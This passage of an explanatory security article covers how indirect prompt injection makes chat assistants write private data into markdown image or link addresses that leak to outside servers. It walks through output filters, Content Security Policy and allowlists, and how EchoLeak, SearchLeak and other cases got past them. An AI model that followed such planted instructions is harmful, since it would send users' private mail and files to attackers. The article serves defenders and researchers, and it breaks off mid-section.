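# Image and link safeguards in chat assistants, and why attackers get past them

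## How a chat reply becomes a request to an outside server

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot write their replies in markdown, a plain-text notation for links, images and formatting. A part of the chat program called the renderer turns that text into the page the user sees. If the reply contains an image, the renderer loads it from whatever address the model wrote. An outsider whose text the assistant reads, in an email or on a web page, may be able to make the model write an image address that points to the outsider's server and contains some of the user's private data. When the renderer requests the image, it sends that data to the server. Security researchers call this unauthorised transfer of private data exfiltration.

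Companies have responded with reply filters, browser rules, lists of approved domains, checks on exact addresses, and detectors, but researchers have bypassed at least one example of each. What a web address carries and which program handles it at each step help explain why.

### What a web address carries

The internet standard for addresses, which Berners-Lee et al. (2005) set out in *URI Generic Syntax*, divides an address into parts. Here is a schematic one, on a domain ending reserved for examples, so that it leads nowhere:

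`https://pictures.example/holiday/beach.png?note=PRIVATE-TEXT`

The scheme, `https`, tells the browser which protocol to use. The host, `pictures.example`, names the server. The path, `/holiday/beach.png`, usually points to a file or page on that server, and the query, everything after the question mark, adds details. On an honest site, the query might contain a picture's width or the words of a search, but it can carry any kind of information, including a sentence from someone's inbox.

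To fetch the picture, the browser finds the server by its host name, connects, and sends it the path and query, which the server needs to determine what to return. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so the server's owner can read the query later. Even if the server returns a blank image or an error message, its owner has the data, because the browser sent it with the request.

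Some addresses end in a fragment, a piece after a number sign that marks a place within a page. The browser removes the fragment before it makes the request, but every other part of the address can carry data. This includes the host name, because whoever runs a domain can see which of its subdomains other computers look up. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks prompt injection attacks into components, lists these lookups as a separate channel. A safeguard that inspects only the query misses data in the host name and the path.

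### Planted instructions, and why models follow them

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone plants instructions in content that an assistant will later read, and the model follows them without the attacker ever talking to the assistant. The attacker can leave the text on a public page and wait for a search to bring it up, email it to a person whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick the user into pasting it. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the user could not see them.

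Planted text does nothing until the assistant retrieves it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) fairly objects that earlier demonstrations often showed what happens after retrieval, but not whether an ordinary question would trigger it. Retrieval is a real obstacle for the attacker when the assistant searches a large collection of documents, but much less of one when it summarises today's mail, since the attacker's message arrives with the rest.

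A language model has no dependable way to tell the instructions of its developer or user from instructions in the text it retrieves. A secretary who opens a letter telling her to post her employer's bank statements to a stranger knows that the order did not come from her employer. A chat program, however, joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved text into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions wherever they appear in that sequence and cannot reliably rank them by where they came from.

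In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, the comparison most web developers think of first. SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A program can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV asking the tool to approve it. The model processes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as text to continue.

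Developers train models to give priority to the real instructions, mark outside text as data, and run detectors over it. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but a model does not respond the same way every time, and an attacker can phrase an instruction in countless ways. David C describes the measures as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain one, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

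He suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing, and putting the protection in ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model writes. Most safeguards against the image leak follow this reasoning and act on the address after the model has written it, rather than trying to fix the model.

### The path of a request

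The table shows the data's path from the planted text to the outside server and the safeguard that can act at each step. A given product may lack some of these safeguards.

| Step | What happens | Safeguard at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The assistant reads an email, page or file that contains planted instructions | A detector that looks for such instructions |
| Generation | The model follows them and writes private data into an image or link address | Training, and marks that label outside text as data |
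| Reply | The model's markdown passes to the chat program | An output filter, code that removes or neutralises links and images |
| Rendering | The renderer turns the markdown into an image on the page | An allowlist (a list of permitted destinations), or an exact-address check, which approves one complete address at a time |
| Loading | The browser prepares to request the image | A Content Security Policy (CSP), rules from the website on where the browser may load images from |
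| Receipt | The server logs the address | None, if the server belongs to the attacker |

The boundaries between these safeguards vary by product. An output filter may use an allowlist, and a CSP contains one. When an assistant opens a web page itself, the request may be a server-side fetch, which comes from the company's server instead of the user's browser. A CSP is an instruction to a browser, so it doesn't apply to such a request, and the company has to place its check in front of its own server.

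In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a user's work email and files, had a detector, an output filter and a content security policy (CSP). Researchers at Aim Security built an attack, EchoLeak, that got past all three and used one email to send internal data to an outside server. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* and report that each safeguard stopped the plain version. The filter removed ordinary links, and the CSP blocked images from unapproved domains, so the researchers had to find a separate flaw in each safeguard and chain the flaws together. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, before EchoLeak was made public in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

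### Links that need a click and images that do not

An address in a reply can leak data in two main ways. If the reply displays it as a link, the browser doesn't request it until the user clicks. If the reply displays it as an image, the browser requests it as soon as the renderer puts the image on the page. Researchers call the image version zero-click because the user doesn't have to click the image for the data to leak.

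The term "zero-click" slightly overstates how little the victim does. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as working without user interaction, but in their threat model the victim asks Copilot something in the course of normal work, and the leak happens when Copilot answers. The victim doesn't have to click a link, so a careful person loses the one chance to notice an odd link and leave it alone. The paper's title also calls EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click exploit of its kind in a production system. That is disputable, because the image leaks that researchers demonstrated in ChatGPT and Bing Chat two years earlier needed no click on the image either.

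Links still deserve attention because a markdown link's visible text can differ from its address. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which the link carried private data in characters that the user could not see. Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon responded to a similar flaw in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

Link previews can send a request without a click, because Slack, Discord, Teams and similar programs automatically open a link to show a small summary of the page. The security company PromptArmor warns that this happens when an assistant posts its replies in a messaging app. Willison (2024) passes on a note from Rehberger that an app posting to Slack can prevent this by switching off previews for its own messages.

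### The three conditions

Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an assistant into handing over private data when three conditions hold, which he calls the lethal trifecta: the assistant has access to the data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. If any one is missing, this particular theft fails, because the attacker has no data to steal, no way to instruct the assistant, or no way to get the data out.

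Vendors can rarely choose freely which of the three conditions to remove. A mail assistant must read private mail to be useful, and it is not much use if it ignores messages from strangers. The easiest condition to remove is a way to send data out, and Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed these flaws by blocking it. GitHub did so in 2024 after a report about Copilot Chat, its coding assistant, which could see private and untrusted code together and could display images. According to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, GitHub disabled markdown images from untrusted domains.

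Images are only one of many ways to send data out. An assistant might also send it by email, post it in a public comment or include it in a request for a web page. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* also includes attacks that don't send data anywhere, such as deleting files. Even a flawless image safeguard would not make planted instructions any less effective for these other attacks.

### From the first reports to the present

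Two people found the image leak in ChatGPT within days of each other in 2023. Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found it at the end of March. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found it in early April, by his own account in *ChatGPT Plugins*. Samoilenko's report was public by 14 April, when Willison (2023) drew attention to it in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*.

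In the version Samoilenko described in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, a user copies text from a hostile website and pastes it into the chat without reading it. He reported that the attack sometimes failed for no visible reason, and that it extracted the user's earlier questions easily but passwords and keys only with great difficulty. He advised OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from replying with markdown images at all.

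Rehberger reported the flaw to OpenAI by email in April and later recalled that the company had little interest in fixing it. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness, acted sooner than OpenAI. It introduced a content security policy (CSP) that let the browser load images only from a few trusted domains. The date of this fix is slightly uncertain. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written in 2026, gives May 2023, but the blog's *Bing Chat*, written at the time, records a report on 8 April and a notice on 15 June that a fix was in place. Microsoft may have told him some weeks after the change.

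OpenAI introduced its first countermeasure in December 2023. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web version began checking with an OpenAI server whether the address was safe. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed the change but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI had not blocked outside images altogether. OpenAI did not say what criteria the server used, and Rehberger's quick tests, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, showed that some images from arbitrary domains still loaded. OpenAI did not explain its present check, which tests whether the exact address was already public on the web, until January 2026.

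By then, researchers had found the same flaw in many products. In 2024, Rehberger listed eleven systems in which he had found and reported the image leak, including Anthropic's Claude, Discord and five Google products. Willison's June 2025 list, which covers data theft through prompt injection more broadly, adds Slack, Mistral's Le Chat and xAI's Grok. He notes that vendors fixed almost all of the cases promptly. These lists show what researchers could demonstrate, but they are poor evidence of how often criminals have stolen data this way, and a product may be missing only because nobody has tested it.

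In January 2026, Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* described a leak from Superhuman's email assistant. The assistant's content security policy (CSP) trusted a Google domain that could also store data sent to it. Superhuman issued a fix. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported another flaw in how ChatGPT handled links and images.

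## Filters that remove links and images from the reply

Samoilenko advised OpenAI in 2023 to stop displaying any images in replies. A company that wants to keep some links and images can instead pass each reply through an output filter, which searches the model's text for anything written as a link or an image and then deletes it or makes it harmless. The filter can make a link harmless by keeping the visible words and removing the address, or by marking the whole link as code so that the chat program displays it as plain text.

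An output filter always treats the same text the same way, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. Microsoft (2025) lists deterministic blocking of known exfiltration methods among its defences against indirect prompt injection. Such a filter stops only the notations its programmers thought of, and a model can write links and images in other ways.

### Two programs, one text

The usual way to write an image in markdown is an exclamation mark, a description in square brackets and an address in round ones:

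`![the beach](https://pictures.example/beach.png)`

A programmer can describe the syntax of links and images with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) and delete every match. Such a filter is quick to write and catches links and images written in the usual way.

Unlike the filter, the renderer uses a parser, a program that works out a text's structure from the full rules of markdown. Those rules allow several ways to write the same link or image. For example, the address can appear beside the words it belongs to or separately, like a footnote. Most versions of markdown also accept HTML, the language of web pages, which has its own notation for links and images, and many chat programs add extensions. If the renderer accepts a notation that the filter has no pattern for, an image written in that notation reaches the page.

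The filter works only if it finds every address that the renderer would turn into a link or image, in every reply the model could write. An attacker needs only one address that the filter misses. The developer can add patterns to catch more addresses, but no number of passed tests proves that the filter catches them all, because the filter and the renderer are separately written programs. An update to the renderer may also make it turn more addresses into links or images while the filter stays the same.

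Pattern matching is harder still because the same characters produce an image in a paragraph but are a literal example in a code block. Unlike a parser, a simple pattern does not distinguish the two, so a strict filter also spoils the answer for a user who asked how to write an image in markdown. Brackets can also be nested, and a regular expression in the strict mathematical sense cannot match nesting of unlimited depth. Finally, deleting a passage joins the text on either side of it, which may form a link that did not exist when the filter searched.

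### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot's filter had this kind of mismatch. Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral, the filter recognised the common notation for links but missed another valid one, which the chat program still turned into a working link.

That gap alone was enough to leak data if the user clicked a link. To avoid needing a click, the researchers used an image instead. The CSP blocked the image until they found an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack, and Microsoft's filter is proprietary, so their account of how the filter works is partly inference.

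Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that this was very long for such a flaw. He attributed some of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. The Decoder reports that Microsoft first attempted a fix in April, but more problems came up in May. Aim held back publication until Microsoft had dealt with them. Microsoft made the final change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

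Only part of that change is public. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images, and links in the notation that the filter had missed, from outside content before the model reads it. This deprives the attacker of ready-made links, but the reply still needs a correct check because the model writes it and can use a notation that never appeared in the email. They also mention reports of an option to exclude outside messages from Copilot's material in certain contexts, which means losing some relevant information.

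### Filtering the parsed document

A developer can avoid the mismatch by running the filter after the parser has interpreted the text. The process has four steps.

1. The parser reads the model's text by the renderer's own rules and builds a tree, a structured description of the document. Each paragraph, link and image becomes a node in the tree.
2. The filter goes through the tree node by node. It keeps the kinds of node on a short list, such as paragraphs, emphasis and tables, and discards every other kind.
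3. When it comes to a link or an image, it takes the address from the node and applies the company's policy, for instance an allowlist. If the policy refuses the address, the filter replaces the node with plain text.
4. The renderer builds the page from the tree that is left and does not go back to the model's text.

For the image above, the tree looks roughly like this:

```
paragraph
  image
    description: the beach
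    address: https://pictures.example/beach.png
```

The parser produces the same kind of node whether the model put the address beside the description or at the end of the reply. The filter therefore needs only one rule for images, whereas a pattern filter needs one for each notation. F(*t*) now equals R(*t*), because the filter and the renderer take their addresses from the same tree. A notation that nobody foresaw does no harm, because the filter finds an image node if the parser recognises it as an image, and the page displays it as text if not.

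The protection depends on the fourth step. Some systems parse the reply, filter the tree, turn the result back into markdown and send that to a chat program, which parses it again. If the two parsers differ, the filter and the chat program can again interpret the same reply differently. This can happen when a company uses one markdown library on its server and another in its phone app.

The filter must handle addresses as carefully as markdown, because if it and the browser identify different parts of an address as the host name, the filter may approve one server while the browser contacts another. A developer can prevent this by having the filter split the address by the browser's rules and pass on the cleaned-up address.

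Reddy and Gujral recommend restricting replies to a safe subset of markdown. In a table that compares defences against each step of EchoLeak, they rate this measure as effective against the gap in the link filter but ineffective against images that load automatically. They attribute the ratings to "our tests" in one sentence, but they call the table theoretical in its caption and say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the ratings are best taken as expert judgement. Their rating for images is sound, because images still load automatically if the subset permits them, so the filter has to check where each one comes from.

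Raw HTML needs separate treatment. Many markdown parsers don't analyse it, but put the whole passage into the syntax tree as a single node and pass it to the browser. A filter that lets such nodes through will miss any image inside them. The simplest fix is to display HTML as plain text. A product that must support some HTML has to parse it by the browser's rules, because browsers repair faulty HTML in ways that a simpler parser may not match.

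A reply can also contain text in another format, such as a diagram or formula written in its own small language. The markdown tree may hold this text only as a block of code, which an extra component later turns into a picture. The component's output may contain links and images that the filter never examined. The developer can stop the component from loading anything from outside, or filter its output before it goes onto the page.

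Text that leaves the chat program is harder to protect. The trackr.live blog post *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues that exposure depends on every program that later displays the output. An assistant that returns raw text to a command line may load no images, but a code editor, link preview or ticketing system that later receives the text may load them. The next program receives the text without the filtered tree and parses it again by its own rules. The company can remove unapproved addresses from the text it exports, but it will miss any link that only the next program's parser recognizes. To catch those links, the receiving program needs its own check.

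### Filters that run too late

A filter that finds every image still fails if the browser has already loaded one. Most chat programs display a reply piece by piece as the model generates it, which is called streaming, so that the user can start reading right away. A filter that waits for the complete reply therefore runs after most of the reply is on the page.

Removing content after it appears is good enough for some purposes. If a filter removes an insult after two seconds, many users will not have read it. But deleting an image does not undo the request that the browser has already sent to load it.

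Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which answers questions using a company's mail, meetings and files, had this fault. Dolev Taler of the security company Varonis discovered it, and Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the cause. Once Copilot had finished generating a reply, Microsoft's filter marked it as code so that the browser would display any HTML in it as text. Until then, the browser treated the HTML as part of the page and loaded the images in it. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first.

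SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) combined the late filter with two other weaknesses. A link to Copilot's search page could contain text that Copilot followed as if the user had typed it, and the CSP allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request. Varonis calls it a one-click leak because the victim had to click the link to start the attack, although the image itself needed no click. The attack isn't strictly indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrived as the user's own question rather than in an email or document that Copilot retrieved. From the reply onwards, the data took the same path as in EchoLeak.

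In its demonstration, Varonis extracted the subject line of an email. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes, and an attacker could have targeted anything the user could open. Varonis considers all three weaknesses necessary to the attack, so a filter that acted in time would have been enough to stop it.

Microsoft published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis explained the attack. The advisory states that the company has fully mitigated the flaw and that customers do not need to do anything. It does not describe the change, so it is unclear whether Microsoft moved the filter, closed one of the other gaps or did both.

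Varonis recommends cleaning the output during rendering instead of afterwards. The chat program can still stream the reply by displaying ordinary words as they arrive and holding back anything that might be the start of a link or image. It displays the held text once the parser has the whole element and the filter has approved its address. The user waits, at most, for the model to finish writing that element.

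Some notations put the address of a link or image at the end of the reply, so the parser can identify the earlier words as a link or image only when it reaches the address. The tree then changes in a place that the filter has already passed. The program therefore has to run the filter on every change to the tree before the change reaches the page, so that each address is checked before the browser first requests it.

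The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* places SearchLeak in a series with EchoLeak and Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack on the consumer version of Copilot that Microsoft patched in January 2026. It counts three disclosures in six months, each bypassing protections that the previous fix should have established, but EchoLeak was published a year before SearchLeak. SearchLeak also doesn't show that Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak's filter problem failed, because the filter missed a notation in EchoLeak but ran too late in SearchLeak. The CSP weakness is closer to a repeat, because both attacks relied on an approved Microsoft service that fetched addresses for others.

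### Severity scores and known use

Microsoft labels both flaws critical. The numerical scores vary more, and Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) disagree about each flaw.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| NVD's score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Main fault in the filter | It missed a valid notation | It ran after the browser had displayed the reply |
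| Click needed | None | One, on the link that starts the attack |
| Known malicious use | None reported | None reported |

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. The entry for EchoLeak in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) breaks down both scores. Microsoft and the NVD agree on how easy the flaw was to exploit, which contributes 3.9. Microsoft's answers give an impact of 4.7 and the NVD's give 3.6, because Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data. The formula adds the two parts and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the harm spreads. The NVD's score is therefore 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5, and Microsoft's is 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), which rounds to 9.3.

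Microsoft and the NVD disagreed about SearchLeak because Microsoft counted the victim's click as a necessary user action and the NVD did not. Microsoft's answer fits the attack better, since nothing happened until the victim opened the link. News reports differ on whether the two scores were different. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives both scores, while The Next Web says the NVD's entry also shows Microsoft's 6.5. The change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) supports The Hacker News, since it shows that the NVD received Microsoft's values on 4 June and added its own on 8 June.

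Microsoft rated EchoLeak far more severe than SearchLeak, and the click that SearchLeak requires explains less than half of the difference. Adding a required click to EchoLeak's values would lower its score to 8.2. The rest of the difference comes from Microsoft scoring SearchLeak as confined to one component and as altering no data, even though both attacks took a user's private data from Copilot and sent it to an outside server. The NVD gave the two flaws identical values on every metric.

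Nobody has reported a real attack with either flaw. Microsoft told Fortune that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded its exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak also marks the flaw as not exploited, but it dates from before Varonis published the details. Much of this depends on Microsoft's own account, since Microsoft runs the servers that would hold traces of an attack. The *CVE-2026-42824* page lists a public exploit on GitHub, but the only repository it links to is, by its own description, an archive of technology newsletters.

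## Browser rules on where images may come from

When an image gets past the output filter, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the next safeguard is the website's Content Security Policy (CSP), which the user's browser enforces. The browser checks the image's address before it contacts the server, whatever notation the model used. By then the renderer has already interpreted the model's text, so the browser does not have to predict the result as a filter does.

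The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, defines how these rules work in its Content Security Policy (CSP) specification. The latest version, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), is a working draft, but mainstream browsers already enforced earlier versions ten years ago. W3C designed CSP mainly against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run on someone else's page. It recommends CSP as a second layer of defence, not as a replacement for careful input handling.

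### How the policy reaches the browser

The server sends the policy in a header, a line of information that comes before the page itself. Here is an invented one:

`Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none'; script-src 'self'; img-src https://pictures.example/holiday/ https://*.cdn.example`

Semicolons separate the directives, and each directive covers one type of content. This policy allows scripts only from the page's own site (`'self'`) and images only from the two sources listed after `img-src`. The `default-src` directive applies to types that have no directive of their own, and its value here, `'none'`, blocks them all. If a policy has neither `img-src` nor `default-src`, the browser loads images from anywhere.

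Nothing in the model's reply can loosen the policy. A page's HTML can include another policy, but the browser enforces them all, so an attacker who managed to add one could only block more content. Developers can also set their own policy in the HTML, but it doesn't apply to anything that comes before it on the page.

A developer can still leave gaps. W3C explains in the previous version of the standard that a policy covers only the response it arrives with. The server therefore has to send the policy with every page that displays replies. Companies also use a report-only header to try out a policy. With that header alone, the browser reports forbidden images but still loads them.

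An enforced policy can also produce reports, and a blocked image in a chat reply is a useful sign of an attack. The company should handle these reports with care because they may copy the user's private text into its logs. The browser removes the fragment and any username or password from the blocked address but leaves the query, which can contain that text.

### Comparing an address with the list

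For each image, the browser goes through the sources after `img-src` until it finds one that matches. It compares four parts of the address:

- **Scheme:** A source that starts with `https` matches only `https` addresses. One that starts with `http` matches both, because W3C always permits the move to a secure connection.
- **Host:** The names must be identical, apart from capital letters. A source that starts with `*.` matches subdomains at any depth but not the domain itself.
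- **Port:** This number distinguishes the services on one server. A source without a port matches only the scheme's usual port.
- **Path:** A source without a path matches every path on the host. If the path ends in a slash, the source matches everything under it. Otherwise, the paths must be the same.

The invented policy gives these verdicts on four addresses:

| Image address | Verdict | Reason |
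|---|---|---|
| `https://pictures.example/holiday/beach.png?note=PRIVATE-TEXT` | Load | All four parts match the first source |
| `https://pictures.example/work/desk.png` | Block | The host matches, but the path is outside `/holiday/` |
| `https://eu.img.cdn.example/logo.png` | Load | The second source covers all subdomains of `cdn.example` |
| `https://outside.example/beach.png?note=PRIVATE-TEXT` | Block | Neither source matches the host |

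The first image loads even though its address contains private text, because the browser ignores the query when it checks an address against the policy. A policy also cannot specify a query. Smith (2014) noticed that a draft of the standard gave an example source with a query, which the draft's own syntax did not allow. Firefox once took queries into account by mistake, and Mozilla fixed this after a user, kontakt, reported the bug in *Content Security Policy path matching doesn't ignore query strings*.

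A Content Security Policy (CSP) limits which hosts can receive a request but not what the request contains, so it protects the user's data only if every host it lists is a safe recipient.

### What happens on a redirect

A server can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the browser to another address. If the browser checked only the first address, an approved site could redirect it to any server.

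To prevent this, the browser repeats the test before it follows each redirect. It compares the scheme, host and port as before but ignores any path in the policy. Suppose `https://pictures.example/holiday/old.png` redirects to another address. If the new address is on `outside.example`, the browser stops without contacting that server. If it is `https://pictures.example/work/desk.png`, the image loads, although the browser would block that address if the page requested it directly.

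A test on Searchfox, a site for searching Firefox's source code, requires the browser to block an image that redirects away from the permitted site. A test from WebKit, Safari's browser engine, requires a redirected image to load even though its path doesn't match the policy.

W3C chose to ignore the path after a redirect because of a different attack, in which the attacker writes the policy. For example, a members' site might redirect `/me` to a page named after whoever is logged in. A hostile website could send its visitors a policy that permits only `/me` and `/anna` on that site, then try to load `/me` as an image. If the browser compared paths after the redirect, it would block the request for everyone except Anna, and the hostile site could detect the difference. It could identify other visitors by trying more names. Ignoring the path prevents this because every guess gives the same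 result.

Mike West, a Google engineer who edited the standard, explained on W3C's mailing list that the rule was meant to stop this kind of repeated guessing. He acknowledged that a hostile site could still detect a redirect from one host to another. The working group had no good solution for that and accepted the risk as a compromise.

Level 2 of the standard introduced the rule, which conflicted with how most browsers had implemented Level 1. WebKit adopted it in April 2016, according to a change log entry by the developer dbates (*CSP*, 2016).

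A path in a policy gives little protection. Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) note in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* that complex websites often have redirectors, pages that forward the browser to another address. If a policy permits one, an attacker may be able to use it to reach any path on any listed host. A developer who lists `https://pictures.example/holiday/` should therefore be willing to trust all of `pictures.example`.

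Because of the redirect rule, a browser can block an image that an application has approved. An application's own check, for instance in an output filter, usually examines only the address in the model's reply. If that address is on an approved host that redirects to `outside.example`, the application approves the image, but the browser checks the new address and blocks it. This protection applies only when a browser with a policy makes the request. A company that loads images from its own server has to check each new address before following a redirect, or refuse redirects altogether.

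### Requests that the policy does not cover

A browser can apply a content security policy (CSP) only to requests it makes itself. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser's only request went to an approved Microsoft service, which fetched the outside address itself, so the browser had no redirect to check. A CSP can block a redirect to an outside server, but not a server-side fetch that carries the same data there. Phone and desktop apps that display replies without a browser may have no such policy.

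A policy also covers only certain types of request. W3C gives the example of a policy that blocks all images, scripts and fonts but has no `default-src`, so data can still leave the page through other types of request. W3C recommends adding `default-src 'none'`. Another W3C example blocks everything by default but allows images from any host, so data can still leak through image requests. How well a policy prevents leaks depends on its most permissive directive.

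The standard has a directive that restricts where a page sends forms, but none that restricts where ordinary links lead when the user clicks them. A strict image rule therefore does not block a link that contains private data, so the output filter has to handle it.

### Leaks under a strict policy

*Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld, 2016) tests whether an attacker who has already added content to a page can get data out of it despite a strict policy. The policy allows scripts from the page's own site and blocks everything else. The paper examines prefetching, which browsers use to make pages load faster. In DNS prefetching, the browser looks up a host's numerical address before the user needs it. In resource prefetching, it downloads a page or file in advance.

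The researchers generated a test page for each combination of settings they wanted to try, such as whether the page used HTTPS and how the attacker's content got onto it. Each page contained a unique identifier. They opened the pages in twelve desktop and mobile browsers and counted a leak when a page's identifier reached a server they controlled.

All twelve browsers leaked, one of them only under certain conditions. Nine of them supported CSP. The other three did not, so their leaks are not evidence of how well it works. Many of the leaks required the attacker to put HTML or a script on the page, which a chat program can prevent by displaying HTML as text.

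Van Acker and colleagues also visited 879,407 pages on the 10,000 most popular domains. They found a CSP on 31,364 pages, but only 1,322 of those policies, about 4%, blocked every ordinary request to an attacker's domain. Many of the other sites may have wanted only to restrict scripts rather than prevent leaks.

Part of the trouble was that experts disagreed about whether CSP should prevent leaks. The Mozilla researchers who first proposed CSP had promised it would. Van Acker and colleagues quote one later participant in W3C's discussions who denied that this had ever been a goal, and another who thought it was not worth trying to block every route for leaks. West did not want to give up entirely on preventing them. Meanwhile, other researchers had built security systems that relied on CSP to stop data from leaking.

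W3C has since clarified its position in the current draft, where a short section on exfiltration describes CSP as a way to reduce leaks by listing the servers a page may contact. Under the draft's prefetching rule, if the policy has a `default-src`, the browser may prefetch resources only from hosts that at least one directive permits. Without a `default-src`, it may prefetch from anywhere.

The draft's prefetching steps still contain an error. They check for the result "Allowed", but the comparison they rely on returns "Matches", so a browser that followed them literally would block every prefetch under a policy with a `default-src`. The accompanying explanation makes the intended behavior clear. The draft has no explicit rule for DNS prefetching.

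The 2016 results come from browsers that are long out of date, including Chrome 42 and Firefox 37. Neither those results nor a new rule in a draft establishes whether current browsers still leak. Finding out would require repeating the test on current versions.

### How often lists of approved domains fail

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google studied a different weakness, which is that a policy may list domains that are unsafe to allow. They collected 26,011 distinct policies from a Google index of about 100 billion pages, then checked automatically how many an attacker could bypass to run a script.

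To get past a list of approved script sources, an attacker needs a listed domain that will return code the attacker chooses. Many do so by accident. For example, some services return their data inside a function call and let the requester name the function. The researchers searched the index for addresses that looked like such services, changed the function name in each request, and checked whether the new name appeared at the start of the response. They found 194,908 domains with such services. Another 101,330 entries on their list of unsafe domains hosted AngularJS, a programming library that can run code it finds in a page.

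| Policies | Number | Bypassable for any reason | With an unsafe domain on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Enforced policies that restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| Strict policies | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

The figure of almost 95% exaggerates how often the lists themselves were at fault, because most of the policies contained a keyword that permits any script written directly into the page. That keyword defeats the protection however good the list is. The strict policies are a better test of the lists, because they exclude the keyword and any source that permits every host. About 42% of these policies still listed an unsafe domain. Weichselbaum and colleagues regard their figures as a minimum, since an automated search misses weaknesses that are specific to one site.

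Policies that listed very few hosts were fairly safe, but the researchers could bypass 94.8% of those that listed 12, the median number. Popular domains were no safer, as 14 of the 15 that policies most often listed for scripts had an unsafe service.

These percentages can't be used to estimate what share of image lists are unsafe, because a script attack depends on what the approved domain sends back, while an image leak depends on where the data in the request goes. A domain that returns an attacker's code is unsafe for scripts, but it may still be safe for images if it keeps its logs private and forwards nothing. Another domain may return only harmless pictures but still leak data because it fetches outside addresses on request, as the Microsoft services did in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. For both scripts and images, a longer list gives an attacker more domains to try.

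The remedy for scripts doesn't work for images either. Weichselbaum and colleagues propose replacing the list of allowed addresses with a nonce, a random value that the server puts in the policy and on each script it trusts. An attacker can't guess the value, so the browser blocks the attacker's script. But under the standard, browsers check images only by address, so a nonce has no effect on them. Even if it did, the chat program would have to decide which of the model's images to give a nonce, which is the same problem the output filter faces.

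In a later study, *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to trace the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over time. They found that attackers could bypass some seemingly secure lists through domains that had expired or that the developer had mistyped. This weakness does affect images, because anyone who registers such a domain receives every request the browser sends there, including any private data in an image address.

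## Why an approved domain is not a safe recipient

A company that puts a domain on its allowlist accepts that the domain's owner may see whatever the browser sends there, and assumes that nobody else can. If nobody else can, an attacker who gets private data into an approved image address gains nothing, because the data goes only to a recipient the company already trusts.

An allowlist protects the user's data only if the attacker cannot learn what a request to any host on the list contains. Neither a browser nor an output filter can test this condition, because they compare names, and a host's name does not determine who can learn what a request to it contains. A host may have thousands of customers who can read what arrives for them, or it may pass requests on to other servers. An entry may cover more hosts than the developer intended, and a domain may change owners after the developer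 approves it.

### Hosts with many customers

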